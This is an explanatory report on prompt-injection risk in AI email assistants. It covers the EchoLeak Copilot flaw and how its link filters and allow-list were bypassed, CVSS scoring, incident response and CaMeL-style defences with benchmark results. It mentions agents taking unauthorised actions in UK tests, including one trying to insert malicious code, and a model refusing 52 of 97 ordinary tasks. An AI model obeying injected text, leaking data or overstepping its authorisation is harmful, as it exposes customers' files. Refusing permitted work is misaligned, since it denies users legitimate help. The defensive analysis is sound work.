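| Conditions | The file limit and address list stay switched on |
| Expires | After 90 days, or earlier if a listed event occurs |
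| On expiry | The assistant can summarise mail but not send it |

The most important part of the record is the distinction between tested evidence and judgement. If Nassi and colleagues' medium ratings had gone into such a record, it would have listed all six scores behind them as judgements, and the person signing it would have seen that one point separated medium from high.

Acceptance should end automatically when the developer changes the model, somebody connects a new tool, a control fails or a new attack works against the product. The last line of the table gives the company a reason to renew on time. If expiry had no consequence, a busy department could rely on an old sign-off for years.

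Gemini's history suggests that an annual review is too slow. Google announced its defences in June 2025, SafeBreach had a way past them by August, and Miggo's attack became public the following January. Even a company that watched the news would have learned of SafeBreach's attack late, because SafeBreach published it only months after the November patch. For about three months, Google and the researchers knew of a working attack that customers did not know about. Whoever signs off should therefore assume that an attack of this kind may already exist, and accept the risk only if the company could bear the loss.

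### Insuring the remainder

If the company can't bear that loss alone, insurance can protect its finances, though not its customers' files. To set a price, an insurer needs to know how often claims will arise and how large they will be. The file limit helps the insurer estimate the size of claims, but a rating such as "medium" helps with neither size nor frequency, and the ease of an attack is a poor guide to the number of claims.

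The shared weakness is a harder problem for the insurer. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a £50,000 claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, costing £500,000 in total, and will almost never see more than 25. But if all 1,000 companies use the same model and one new attack works against all of them, the insurer might pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £50 million in the other. The average annual cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the bad year. It could respond by charging more, capping its total payout for any one attack, or excluding AI-related claims.

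The wording of the policy matters as much as its price. A policy may exclude losses caused by generative AI, cover them expressly, or not mention them. The last case is risky for a company using the email assistant. If the policy covers "unauthorised access", the insurer could argue that there was none, because the assistant opened the files with its own valid account and sent them through the company's own mail server. Before relying on insurance, the company should describe that sequence to the insurer and get a written answer about whether the policy would pay. It should also check whether cover depends on particular controls, because the insurer could then reject a claim if the address list had been switched off, even for an afternoon.

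## The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which it named EchoLeak. Its researchers showed that Copilot could use its own valid access to open internal files and pass them to an outsider. An insurer might dispute a claim arising from this sequence of events. Copilot, a widely used assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams, searches an employee's mail, files and chats to answer questions. Microsoft runs it on its own servers, so customers cannot repair it themselves.

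### How an outside email reached internal data

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who knows only an employee's email address. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email whose instructions seem meant for the employee. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and follows the instructions. Its answer contains a web address with internal data written into it, and the employee's software contacts that address automatically when it displays the answer. Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

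Microsoft used one filter to detect injected instructions, another to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of approved addresses to limit where the page could load images from. Aim's researchers got past all three. The list included a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses on request, so the data could leave through an approved address. An interpreter on an allow-list of tools creates the same kind of gap.

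| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim reports the flaw to Microsoft |
| April | Microsoft attempts a first repair and reserves an identifier for the flaw |
| May | Microsoft finds further problems and deploys a repair on its servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft publishes an advisory and Aim publishes its research |

*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, considered five months a very long time to fix such a flaw. He thought this was partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and teach them about a new kind of flaw. However, *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that took about as long to fix. Researchers found it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July. That attack also began with an email and led the assistant to collect data from the inbox,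 but it needed the user to click a link.

Microsoft said EchoLeak had affected no customers, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had recorded no exploitation as of three days after the disclosure. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world attack of its kind, but the only known leaks occurred in researchers' demonstrations.

Customers would have had trouble checking Microsoft's statement for themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in a ChatGPT research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. That agent sent the data out from OpenAI's side, so the customer's own monitoring might not have detected it. The last step of EchoLeak also ran through a Microsoft service. Nothing contradicts Microsoft's statement, but it rests largely on records that only Microsoft holds.

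### What the repair left open

Microsoft closed the route that Aim found. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content, and that customers reportedly gained options to restrict its use of outside messages. These changes do not give the model a boundary between instructions and data, and Gruss told Goldman that a lasting fix would require a redesign.

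Aim sells guardrails, so it benefits if other companies worry about their own assistants. But Willison (2025), the programmer whose rule on privileges David C passed on, reached a similar conclusion, describing EchoLeak as a variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Such an attack is possible when a system combines what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out.

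Miggo's calendar attack on Google Gemini, made public in January 2026, had the same three ingredients and sent data out through a new calendar event. Microsoft's fix could not have prevented it, because the attack targeted another company's product and needed no web link.

### Counting vulnerabilities

Organisations usually manage vulnerabilities by identifying each flaw, rating its severity, repairing it and checking the repair. They identify flaws by their numbers in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that suppliers, customers and scanning tools use the same identifier for each flaw. EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711.

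EchoLeak may not be a single vulnerability. Aim reported several chains of flaws to Microsoft. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, counts three distinct vulnerabilities in the main chain and mentions others the team found along the way.

| Unit of counting | How EchoLeak would count | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The model's susceptibility to instructions in outside text | An instance of an old vulnerability | The entry would stay open for as long as products use current models |
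| Each control that failed | At least three vulnerabilities | Each looks minor without the others |
| The whole route from email to leak | One vulnerability | Someone must decide when a variation becomes a new route |

Microsoft's single entry fits the last row, which is also the most useful unit for a customer because a security team can understand "an outside email can make Copilot disclose internal data" and ask whether the supplier has stopped it.

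### Scoring an attack that works only sometimes

Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, both scored EchoLeak using version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10 (critical) and the NVD gave it 7.5 (high), according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

The base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much harm follows. Microsoft and the NVD agreed on the first part:

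8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9.

The constant 8.22 scales the result. The other numbers represent an attack that is made over a network, has low complexity, and needs no account and no action by the victim. Microsoft and the NVD disagreed about the harm. Both rated the loss of confidentiality as high, but Microsoft added a small loss of integrity and judged that the attack crossed from one security domain into another. Its impact figure was therefore 4.7, compared with the NVD's 3.6. The NVD's total is 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. The formula multiplies the sum by 1.08 for an attack that crosses domains, and 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) gives Microsoft's 9.3.

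CVSS has no field for an attack's success rate. The closest metric is attack complexity, which is low if the attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly and high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. EchoLeak worked only if the employee asked Copilot something that made it retrieve the hostile email. An assessor could therefore have rated the complexity "high", which lowers the metric's value in the scoring formula from 0.77 to 0.44.

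| Assessment of EchoLeak | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's view of the harm | 9.3, critical | 7.5, high |
| The NVD's view of the harm | 7.5, high | 5.9, medium |

"Low" is probably the better choice, because Ravia reports that a single email could be made relevant to questions on many subjects, and an attacker can always send more. Still, two reasonable judgements change the flaw's rating from critical to medium. It would be clearer to score the harm assuming the attack succeeds, and to publish the success rate and test conditions next to the score.

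The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, its estimate for EchoLeak was about 7%, higher than for roughly 94% of the flaws it covers, although Microsoft had closed the attack route 18 months earlier. A security team that prioritized its work by this score would put EchoLeak near the top of its list, even though the team cannot repair the flaw and no longer needs to.

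### Checking a repair on someone else's servers

After repairing an SQL flaw, a programmer can read the new query and see that it is safe. Some parts of a repair to Copilot allow a similar check. A tester can try the link filter on every form of link that the display software accepts, and can search the list of approved addresses for services that forward requests.

The model's own behaviour is harder to check, because the same prompt may produce a different result tomorrow. Microsoft writes in its guidance on AI incidents that the root cause "is not a line of code" but a probability distribution. If the original email worked one time in five, a tester could send it ten times after the repair and see it fail every time, yet the repair may still have done nothing. Ten failures in a row would happen about 11% of the time even without a repair (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). The tester would need 14 failures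 in a row to bring that below 5%, and would still have tested only one email. Microsoft found more problems in May, after its first attempt at a repair in April, which is a reason to test variations as well.

The tester can get a more reliable result by leaving the model out. The tester writes a harmful answer, gives it directly to the software that displays answers, and checks that no data leaves. An assessor would also leave the model out when testing the email assistant's address limits.

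Copilot's customers could not run such tests on Microsoft's servers. The CVE entry does not list an affected version, since every customer uses whatever version Microsoft is running. The heise online article *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports that customers did not need to take any action and that Microsoft published its advisory only for transparency.

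When a vendor repairs a flaw centrally, no customer can forget to install the fix, whereas with ordinary software some companies remain exposed for years after a patch comes out. But a customer that knows about a flaw in its own software can switch the software off until it is fixed. Copilot's customers could not make that choice between January and May 2025 because nobody had told them. Aim had a good reason to wait, since publishing earlier would also have helped attackers find the flaw.

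Aim's statements conflict on what customers could have done. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore outside emails or use data-loss-prevention tags. If the first setting works as described, it would have kept the hostile email away from the model, but Copilot could no longer have answered questions about outside emails.

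A company should find out which settings it has before it needs them. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests disabling an agent's tools or making them read-only, requiring approval for high-impact actions, and revoking the credentials that connect the agent to other systems. It advises choosing reversible measures, which make it easier to act on a suspicion.

### Changes to identifiers and scoring

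The CVE entry for EchoLeak is tagged "exclusively hosted service", which means security teams have no patch to install. Microsoft filed the flaw under CWE-74, a general injection category that covers both prompt injection and SQL injection. A customer who searched the catalogue by this category could not pick out the flaws that have no complete fix.

Aim proposed a narrower category, "LLM scope violation", for cases in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Ravia compares it to the term "stack overflow", which named one kind of memory error and helped engineers develop a specific defence against it. The new term identifies a boundary that software could enforce, between an outsider's text and internal data, but it covers only part of the problem. For example, an email that makes an assistant leave out an urgent complaint would be a prompt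 injection but not necessarily a scope violation.

In July 2026, CISA and four allied agencies published a guide to disclosing vulnerabilities. The guide advises suppliers against silent fixes and recommends CVE numbers for flaws they find themselves, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). Both recommendations matter more for hosted products, because a supplier can change its servers without customers noticing. They also make it more pressing to decide what counts as one flaw. Attack tools such as PISmith can reword a few tricks thousands of times, so a catalogue with an entry for each wording would be of little use. Suppliers could instead publish one entry for each attack route and update it when a new wording reopens that route.

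Microsoft recommends adding AI-specific categories to existing incident severity scales. Without them, responders file AI incidents under generic headings that hide how serious the incidents are.

### Detecting and containing a deceived agent

If strangers can deceive a company's assistant, the company needs to notice an attack and stop it. NIST held a workshop on managing such incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and later summarised it in *NIST Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST IR 8621). MeriTalk quotes the summary's warning that conventional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI.

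Ordinary monitoring may miss the attack. ExecutiveGov reports that participants found gaps in telemetry, the records a system produces about its own activity. With the email assistant, the file server would record a permitted search and the mail server a message from a valid account, but neither record would show that a stranger's email had caused both. The company would also need to log which texts the model had read before each action and link them to that action with a shared reference number.

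A log that ordinary software writes whenever the assistant retrieves a document is more reliable than asking the assistant what happened, because the log doesn't depend on the model's output. The EchoLeak email told Copilot not to mention the message, so Copilot's answer gave the employee no sign that an outsider was involved. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* recommends sending these logs to the monitoring tools analysts already use, because a separate console for agents is likely to go unwatched.

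The records also matter because investigators often cannot reproduce the incident. The assistant may process the same email correctly the next day. The company therefore has to save the model's version, its instructions, the retrieved documents and the tool calls when the incident happens. Some of this evidence belongs to the supplier. Participants at the workshop called for contracts with notification clauses, audit rights and commitments to preserve evidence. A customer is more likely to get these terms before it signs than during an incident.

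Containment usually starts with disconnecting the affected machine. This may not stop an agent, which can hold credentials for many services. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, told the workshop that AI systems create accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in the inventories responders use, so a team cannot tell how far an attacker could get. Suppose the email assistant can also book deliveries on a courier's website. The company would need a list like this before an incident:

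| Access | Who can revoke it | What staff lose |
|---|---|---|
| Sending mail | The company's mail administrator | Automatic replies |
| Searching the customer-service folder | The company's file administrator | Answers based on customer files |
| Booking deliveries | The holder of the company's account with the courier | Bookings made from emails |
| Using the hosted model | The holder of the company's account with the developer | The whole assistant, including summaries |

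The company should probably revoke the right to send mail first, because files would leave by mail. Next it could cancel the courier's key, since a thief with a copy could use it from any computer even after the company switched off the assistant. The staff would keep their summaries for now, with a warning not to rely on them.

A case from October 2026 shows why the holder of each account belongs on the list. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports that OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their keys to outside providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had been exposed. OpenCode said the leak affected 1.4% of users, some of whom reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the provider that issued a key could cancel it, at the account holder's request, and the account holder might not yet know about the leak.

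NIST plans to update its incident-response guide, SP 800-61, but has set no deadlines. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a Part A for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

### Why prompt injection is not a "control incident"

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies regard an agent's action as instructed when it obeys an attacker's hidden text, so they do not treat prompt injection as the primary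 cause of a control incident.

The exclusion follows from how the agencies divide the subject, even though no operator wants its agent to obey an attacker. Existing definitions of a cybersecurity incident already cover cases where an AI system or its information is the target, while a control incident is one where the AI system is the source of the problem. NIST's slides at the May workshop, *AI Incident Management*, had similarly separated attacks on AI from misuse and malfunction.

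Some AI incidents have no attacker. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests in July 2026 in which the UK's AI Security Institute recorded unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and they found no resulting harm. In one run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, though nobody had told it to. Investigators of such a case would examine the agent's training and task, whereas after a prompt injection they would look for the hostile text, its sender and the controls that let it through.

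The agencies also wrote for a narrower audience than Copilot's customers. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying the guidance is aimed particularly at unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards".

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the NIST document gives inadequate guidance to the victims of rogue agents and to the organisations that deploy them. He also thinks it neglects identity, meaning the accounts and credentials through which agents act. Parnes co-founded the security vendor Mitiga and is its chief operating officer, so he has a commercial interest in persuading these organisations that they need more protection.

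The objection is partly right, because the agencies say their practices may apply to deployers. According to the National Law Review, the practices also call for notifying parties whose systems an agent has compromised, sharing timelines and transcripts with them, and revoking any credentials the agent accessed. But these are mostly instructions for the organisation running the agent. A company whose hosted assistant has leaked files because of a stranger's email is outside the definition, and the general guidance that covers it was found incomplete at NIST's own workshop. Part A of the new SP 800-61 could fill this gap if NIST writes it.

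Responders often have to act before they know the cause of an incident. An expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, made this point in a sponsored article that Lebanon24 summarises. If the email assistant sends 20 customer files to a wrong address, the cause could be a hidden instruction or an ordinary mistake by the model. Responders can see which account acted and what it did, and they should revoke its access before they classify the incident. Microsoft's guidance similarly recommends reducing the harm within the first hour without waiting to find the root cause.

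Whatever the cause turns out to be, the company can then draw on the agencies' recovery practices. The agencies recommend checking that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. Since the model may behave differently the second time, the company should replay the recorded tool calls and check whether its software now blocks them. The agencies also recommend documenting the decision to restart and the accepted residual risk. For the email assistant, the risk owner must sign a new acceptance, because the earlier one expired when the attack succeeded.

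## CaMeL and design that limits a deceived model

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, checks each tool call before the agent makes it, whereas replaying recorded tool calls tests a company's software only after an attack has succeeded. CaMeL assumes that hostile text will sooner or later deceive the language model, and uses ordinary software to limit what the deceived model can do. Filters and trained defences are meant to prevent the deception, but adaptive attackers have broken most of those that researchers tested. Willison (2025) objects in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker only has to find the other 1%.

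### From two models to CaMeL

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes dividing an assistant between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads outside text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools and stores its answers in labelled variables. The privileged model can pass these variables on without reading their contents.

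Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this arrangement. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. When the quarantined model extracts the address, an instruction hidden in the notes makes it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows its plan exactly but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL closes the gap by tracking data. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter gives every value tags, called capabilities, that record its source and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so an address that comes from outside notes still counts as outside data. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool,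 its inputs and their tags, and allows or refuses the call. The system can also ask the user to approve a call that the policy would otherwise refuse.

### The email assistant under CaMeL

Suppose an employee tells the email assistant, "Find out which invoice Ms Khan asks for in her latest email, and send it to her address on file." A thief has taken over Ms Khan's mailbox and hidden an instruction in that email.

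| Step | Ordinary email | Email with the hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The planning model writes a program from the employee's request alone | Read the email, extract the invoice number, find the file, send it to the address on file | The same program |
| The interpreter fetches the email | It tags the text as outside data | It does the same |
| The reading model extracts the invoice number | "Invoice 4417" | "Customer list", because the instruction has deceived the model |
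| The interpreter finds the file | The invoice, which Ms Khan may read | The customer list, which only staff may read |
| A policy checks the message before it leaves | It allows the message | It refuses, or asks the employee |

The hidden instruction cannot make the assistant search other folders or write to a stranger, because the program contains no such step. It can corrupt an existing step, which the policy is meant to catch. The policy compares tags and does not need to recognise hostile text, so the proofs that no guardrail can be complete do not apply to it. But it depends on the company's records being correct. If someone had marked the customer list as readable by customers, the assistant would send the message.

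This example also depends on an employee making a request. An assistant that answers mail automatically can plan only from the company's standing instructions, such as "send each customer the invoice they ask for". A person would have to handle any email that needs something else.

Willison points out a privacy benefit. The planning model never receives the email, so the company could rent a powerful model for planning and run a smaller one on its own machines to process the email.

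### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add an action to the plan. The text can still determine which planned actions the program takes, for example when the plan has one step for complaints and another for orders. Researchers call this branch steering.

The reading model can still produce false text. If an outsider's email causes it to leave an urgent complaint out of a summary, no policy on tool calls will detect the omission. A false statement in an outgoing message can do more harm, for instance if it leads a colleague to ignore a security alert.

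Some user requests let an outsider control what the agent does. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a test in which the user asks an agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planning model responded by writing a program with a branch for every tool. With the policies switched off, an attacker who controlled the file could then choose any of those tools without making the program depart from its plan. Similarly, a user might ask the agent to pay whatever bill is in a document after an attacker has replaced the bill. CaMeL's stated threat model excludes this attack.

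A user can also approve a bad action. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that people tire of repeated approval requests. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through security policies himself, so he is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to do it.

The tracking software has gaps too. Suppose a program first marks a customer as "rich" and removes the mark only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program leaves the mark in place, and CaMeL's interpreter still treats it as public even though it now reveals something about the balance. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop outside the interpreter, where each success or failure can reveal one more bit of a secret. The first gap is harder to exploit because an outsider cannot dictate the program, but a company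 that relies on CaMeL's guarantee still needs this code to be correct.

### The cost in completed tasks

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, which has 16 user tasks and nine attacks. They repeated each task three times, with the data policies on and off, and compared CaMeL with RANDORI, an agent they built.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacked runs that resisted |
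|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 357 of 357 |
| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75%) | 430 of 432 |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (65%) | 432 of 432 |

The policies stopped the few attacks that had got through, but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The 37.5% figure has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points either way because it comes from only 16 different tasks. Other results show a similar drop, however. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard, a system similar to CaMeL, completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without its policies and eight when its developers turned them on. CaMeL completed seven under the same conditions.

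Resistance is high with policies off because, in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool that the plan for that task would never include. Fixing the plan in advance defeats these attacks without any check on the data.

RANDORI lets the planning model, before it reads any outside data, approve a particular piece of that data for use in a sensitive action. Garby and colleagues call this endorsement. It makes tasks such as paying a bill from a file possible again, but both attacks that succeeded against RANDORI replaced the contents of such a file. The comparison with CaMeL is also uneven, because RANDORI enforces only some of CaMeL's policies.

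Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured a different drawback. They compared CaMeL with undefended agents but left the data policies off, so their figures show the downside of keeping the plan fixed and shielding the planner from outside text. Co-author Ilia Shumailov also helped create CaMeL.

In their tests, a central agent called the orchestrator passed work to specialised agents. Giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL was not enough. In one experiment, the user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their plans, but the orchestrator included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to a notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added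 a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering and propose multi-CaMeL as a remedy. It sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter blocks any instruction whose wording depends on a tool's output. They tested both versions on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones adapted from AgentDojo.

| Model | Tasks, no CaMeL | Tasks, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks, multi-CaMeL | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL in each agent |
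|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Multi-CaMeL reduced every attack success rate, measured as a share of attacked tasks, to zero. Fable 5's completion rates are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks. It may have refused them because it associated the test environment with attacks.

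In the table, GPT-5.5 scores 13 points lower with CaMeL, for no apparent benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the zero as evidence that CaMeL provides nothing, because the benchmark contains no adaptive attacks. CaMeL's main benefit is that its guarantee does not depend on which attacks a tester tried, and a fixed list of attacks cannot measure that.

They also suggest that stronger models lose less performance. On a second benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 dropped only from 87.5% to 79.5% under multi-CaMeL. But Fable 5 dropped from 88.4% to 67.9% on the same tasks, so a buyer should not count on the drop disappearing as models improve.

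Most of the failures happened because the program was fixed before the agent had seen any data. If Ms Khan's email mentions that her order came with two invoices, an ordinary agent can look for the second one, but CaMeL can do so only if the planning model allowed for it. Other failures were harder to notice. When an agent could not find data for the requested dates, it sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the program used it.

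### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call against its policies only when the program reaches that call. A long task can therefore fail at its last step, after the company has paid for all the earlier ones. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of possible states, and a model checker then searches every path through the map for one that breaks a rule.

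For the email assistant, the company could state a rule that every path from a file search to an outgoing message must include an approval. If the checker finds a path that breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes it to the planning model, which can add the missing approval and try again. The check is deliberately cautious about loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It also cannot replace the checks made during the run, because some facts, such as who may read a file, become known only then.

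### Simpler designs and their risk treatment

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, most of them simpler than CaMeL. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper shares authors with the CaMeL paper, so it is not an independent endorsement.

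As risk treatments, some designs avoid one part of the risk and reduce another. The table shows how all six designs apply to the email assistant, along with employee approval, the privilege rule that David C passed on, and NIST's advice on agent identity.

| Design | Use in the email assistant | What hostile text can still do | Risk treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list, such as "show unread mail", and never sees the result | Nothing through the model | Avoid |
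| Plan, then execute | The model lists its actions before it reads any mail | Change the content or recipient of a planned message | Avoid unplanned actions |
| Map-reduce | A separate model labels each email as urgent or not | Give its own email the wrong label | Reduce |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads | Corrupt the values that the plan uses | Avoid unplanned actions |
| Code, then execute, as in CaMeL | The plan is a program, and policies check each tool call | Falsify text, or steer between planned steps | Avoid unplanned actions; reduce leaks |
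| Context minimisation | The software deletes a customer's question before the model writes the answer | Influence the first lookup | Reduce |
| Employee approval | A person reviews each message before it goes out | Get past a tired reviewer | Reduce |
| Privilege rule, applied strictly | The assistant has no access to files while it handles a stranger's mail | Falsify a summary | Avoid leaks of files |
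| Agent identity | The assistant has its own short-lived, limited credentials | Misuse whatever those credentials allow | Reduce |

None of these designs shares the risk with anyone, and the risk owner still has to accept whatever the third column describes.

Context minimisation is of little use for this assistant, because it guards against hostile users and the staff have nothing to gain by attacking their own tool. It would matter if customers could chat with the assistant directly. Even a careful employee may approve a message that leaks confidential data, because a deceived model can encode the data in characters that do not appear on the screen, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note. Their advice not to exempt internal mail from approval also applies to the company's list of approved addresses, since a message to a colleague can carry a false request.

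### Privileges and agent identity

If the privilege rule quoted by David C were applied to the whole assistant, the assistant would have only the email author's privileges and could not fetch Ms Khan's invoice. CaMeL avoids this by applying something close to the rule to each model separately. The planning model keeps the employee's privileges because it has read only the employee's words, and the reading model has no privileges. But the reading model's answer determines which file the interpreter fetches, so the email's author still has some influence over a privileged action, and the policy check before sending is therefore necessary.

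NIST has approached the problem through identity management, the systems that establish who is using a computer and what they may do. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project led to ten design tenets, which NIST published on 27 October and Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Each agent should have its own identity, which investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. A record that the agent cannot alter should show what it did.

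Like CaMeL, the tenets require an agent's permissions to be set separately from the model that selects which actions to attempt. They would also help without CaMeL. Before the assistant reads any mail, the company's software could issue a credential that opens only Ms Khan's folder and expires after one request. If the folder holds four files worth £500 each, the largest possible loss would drop from £50,000 to £2,000.

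However, an identity system checks whether the agent may open a file, but normally not whether a stranger's text prompted the request. A deceived assistant could still send one of Ms Khan's files to an approved but wrong address. CaMeL's tags could catch this, which is a reason to use CaMeL and an identity system together. NIST noted in an earlier post that many of the identity problems agents raise have existed for decades. According to Biometric Update, it accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

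### Is the risk permanent?

The case for optimism is that a system can stay secure even if its model remains vulnerable. An attacker cannot add a step to the program by rewording an email, because the planning model writes the program before the system opens the email. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection in much the same way, by making the attacker's wording irrelevant. The company could therefore split the assistant's entry in the risk register into three. It could close "an email adds an action nobody planned" for as long as the interpreter works, but would keep "an email corrupts a planned message" and "an email falsifies a summary" open.

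Official advice conflicts with this less than it appears. David C's claim that prompt injection cannot be fully mitigated is about the model, and he cites Debenedetti and colleagues among the first major publications on limiting the damage through design. His warning therefore does not mean that every consequence of prompt injection is equally unavoidable. The CaMeL paper does not claim to have solved the problem, partly because somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

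The argument against such designs is that companies buy agents to handle work that nobody can plan in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness, because the contents of an email should rarely affect which actions it takes or in what order. That seems right for "send today's schedule to my boss". It is less convincing for another of their examples, replying to an email with the information the sender wants, since the assistant may not know where to look until it has read the email. The losses in later tests suggest that they were too optimistic, although those tests mixed email with other kinds of work.

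The company can roughly estimate what the lost flexibility would cost. Suppose staff give the assistant 100 requests a day. Based on GPT-5.5's results, fixing the plan would make about 13 more of them fail, and based on the banking tests, the policies would add about 29. If an employee paid £24 an hour takes five minutes to put each failure right, the 42 failures cost £84 a day, or £21,000 over 250 working days. This estimate is crude because it adds figures from different tests, and a failure that nobody notices could cost far more than the £2 of staff time assumed here.

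On the earlier assumptions, a 1% attack success rate costs the full-access assistant an expected £36,500 a year, so CaMeL would be worth its price if it prevented most of that loss. With the more robust model, the expected loss is £7,300 a year, and CaMeL would cost more than it saved in an ordinary year. But a new attack that worked half the time would cost £5,000 a day, so CaMeL would make up the difference by preventing three days of such losses.

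The company could limit CaMeL's drawbacks by using it only for requests that both read outside mail and act on it. CaMeL would add little protection to an assistant that can only summarise mail and whose answers load no outside links, because the main harm such an assistant can still do is give staff a false summary.

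## Supply-chain resilience: compromised and withdrawn AI components

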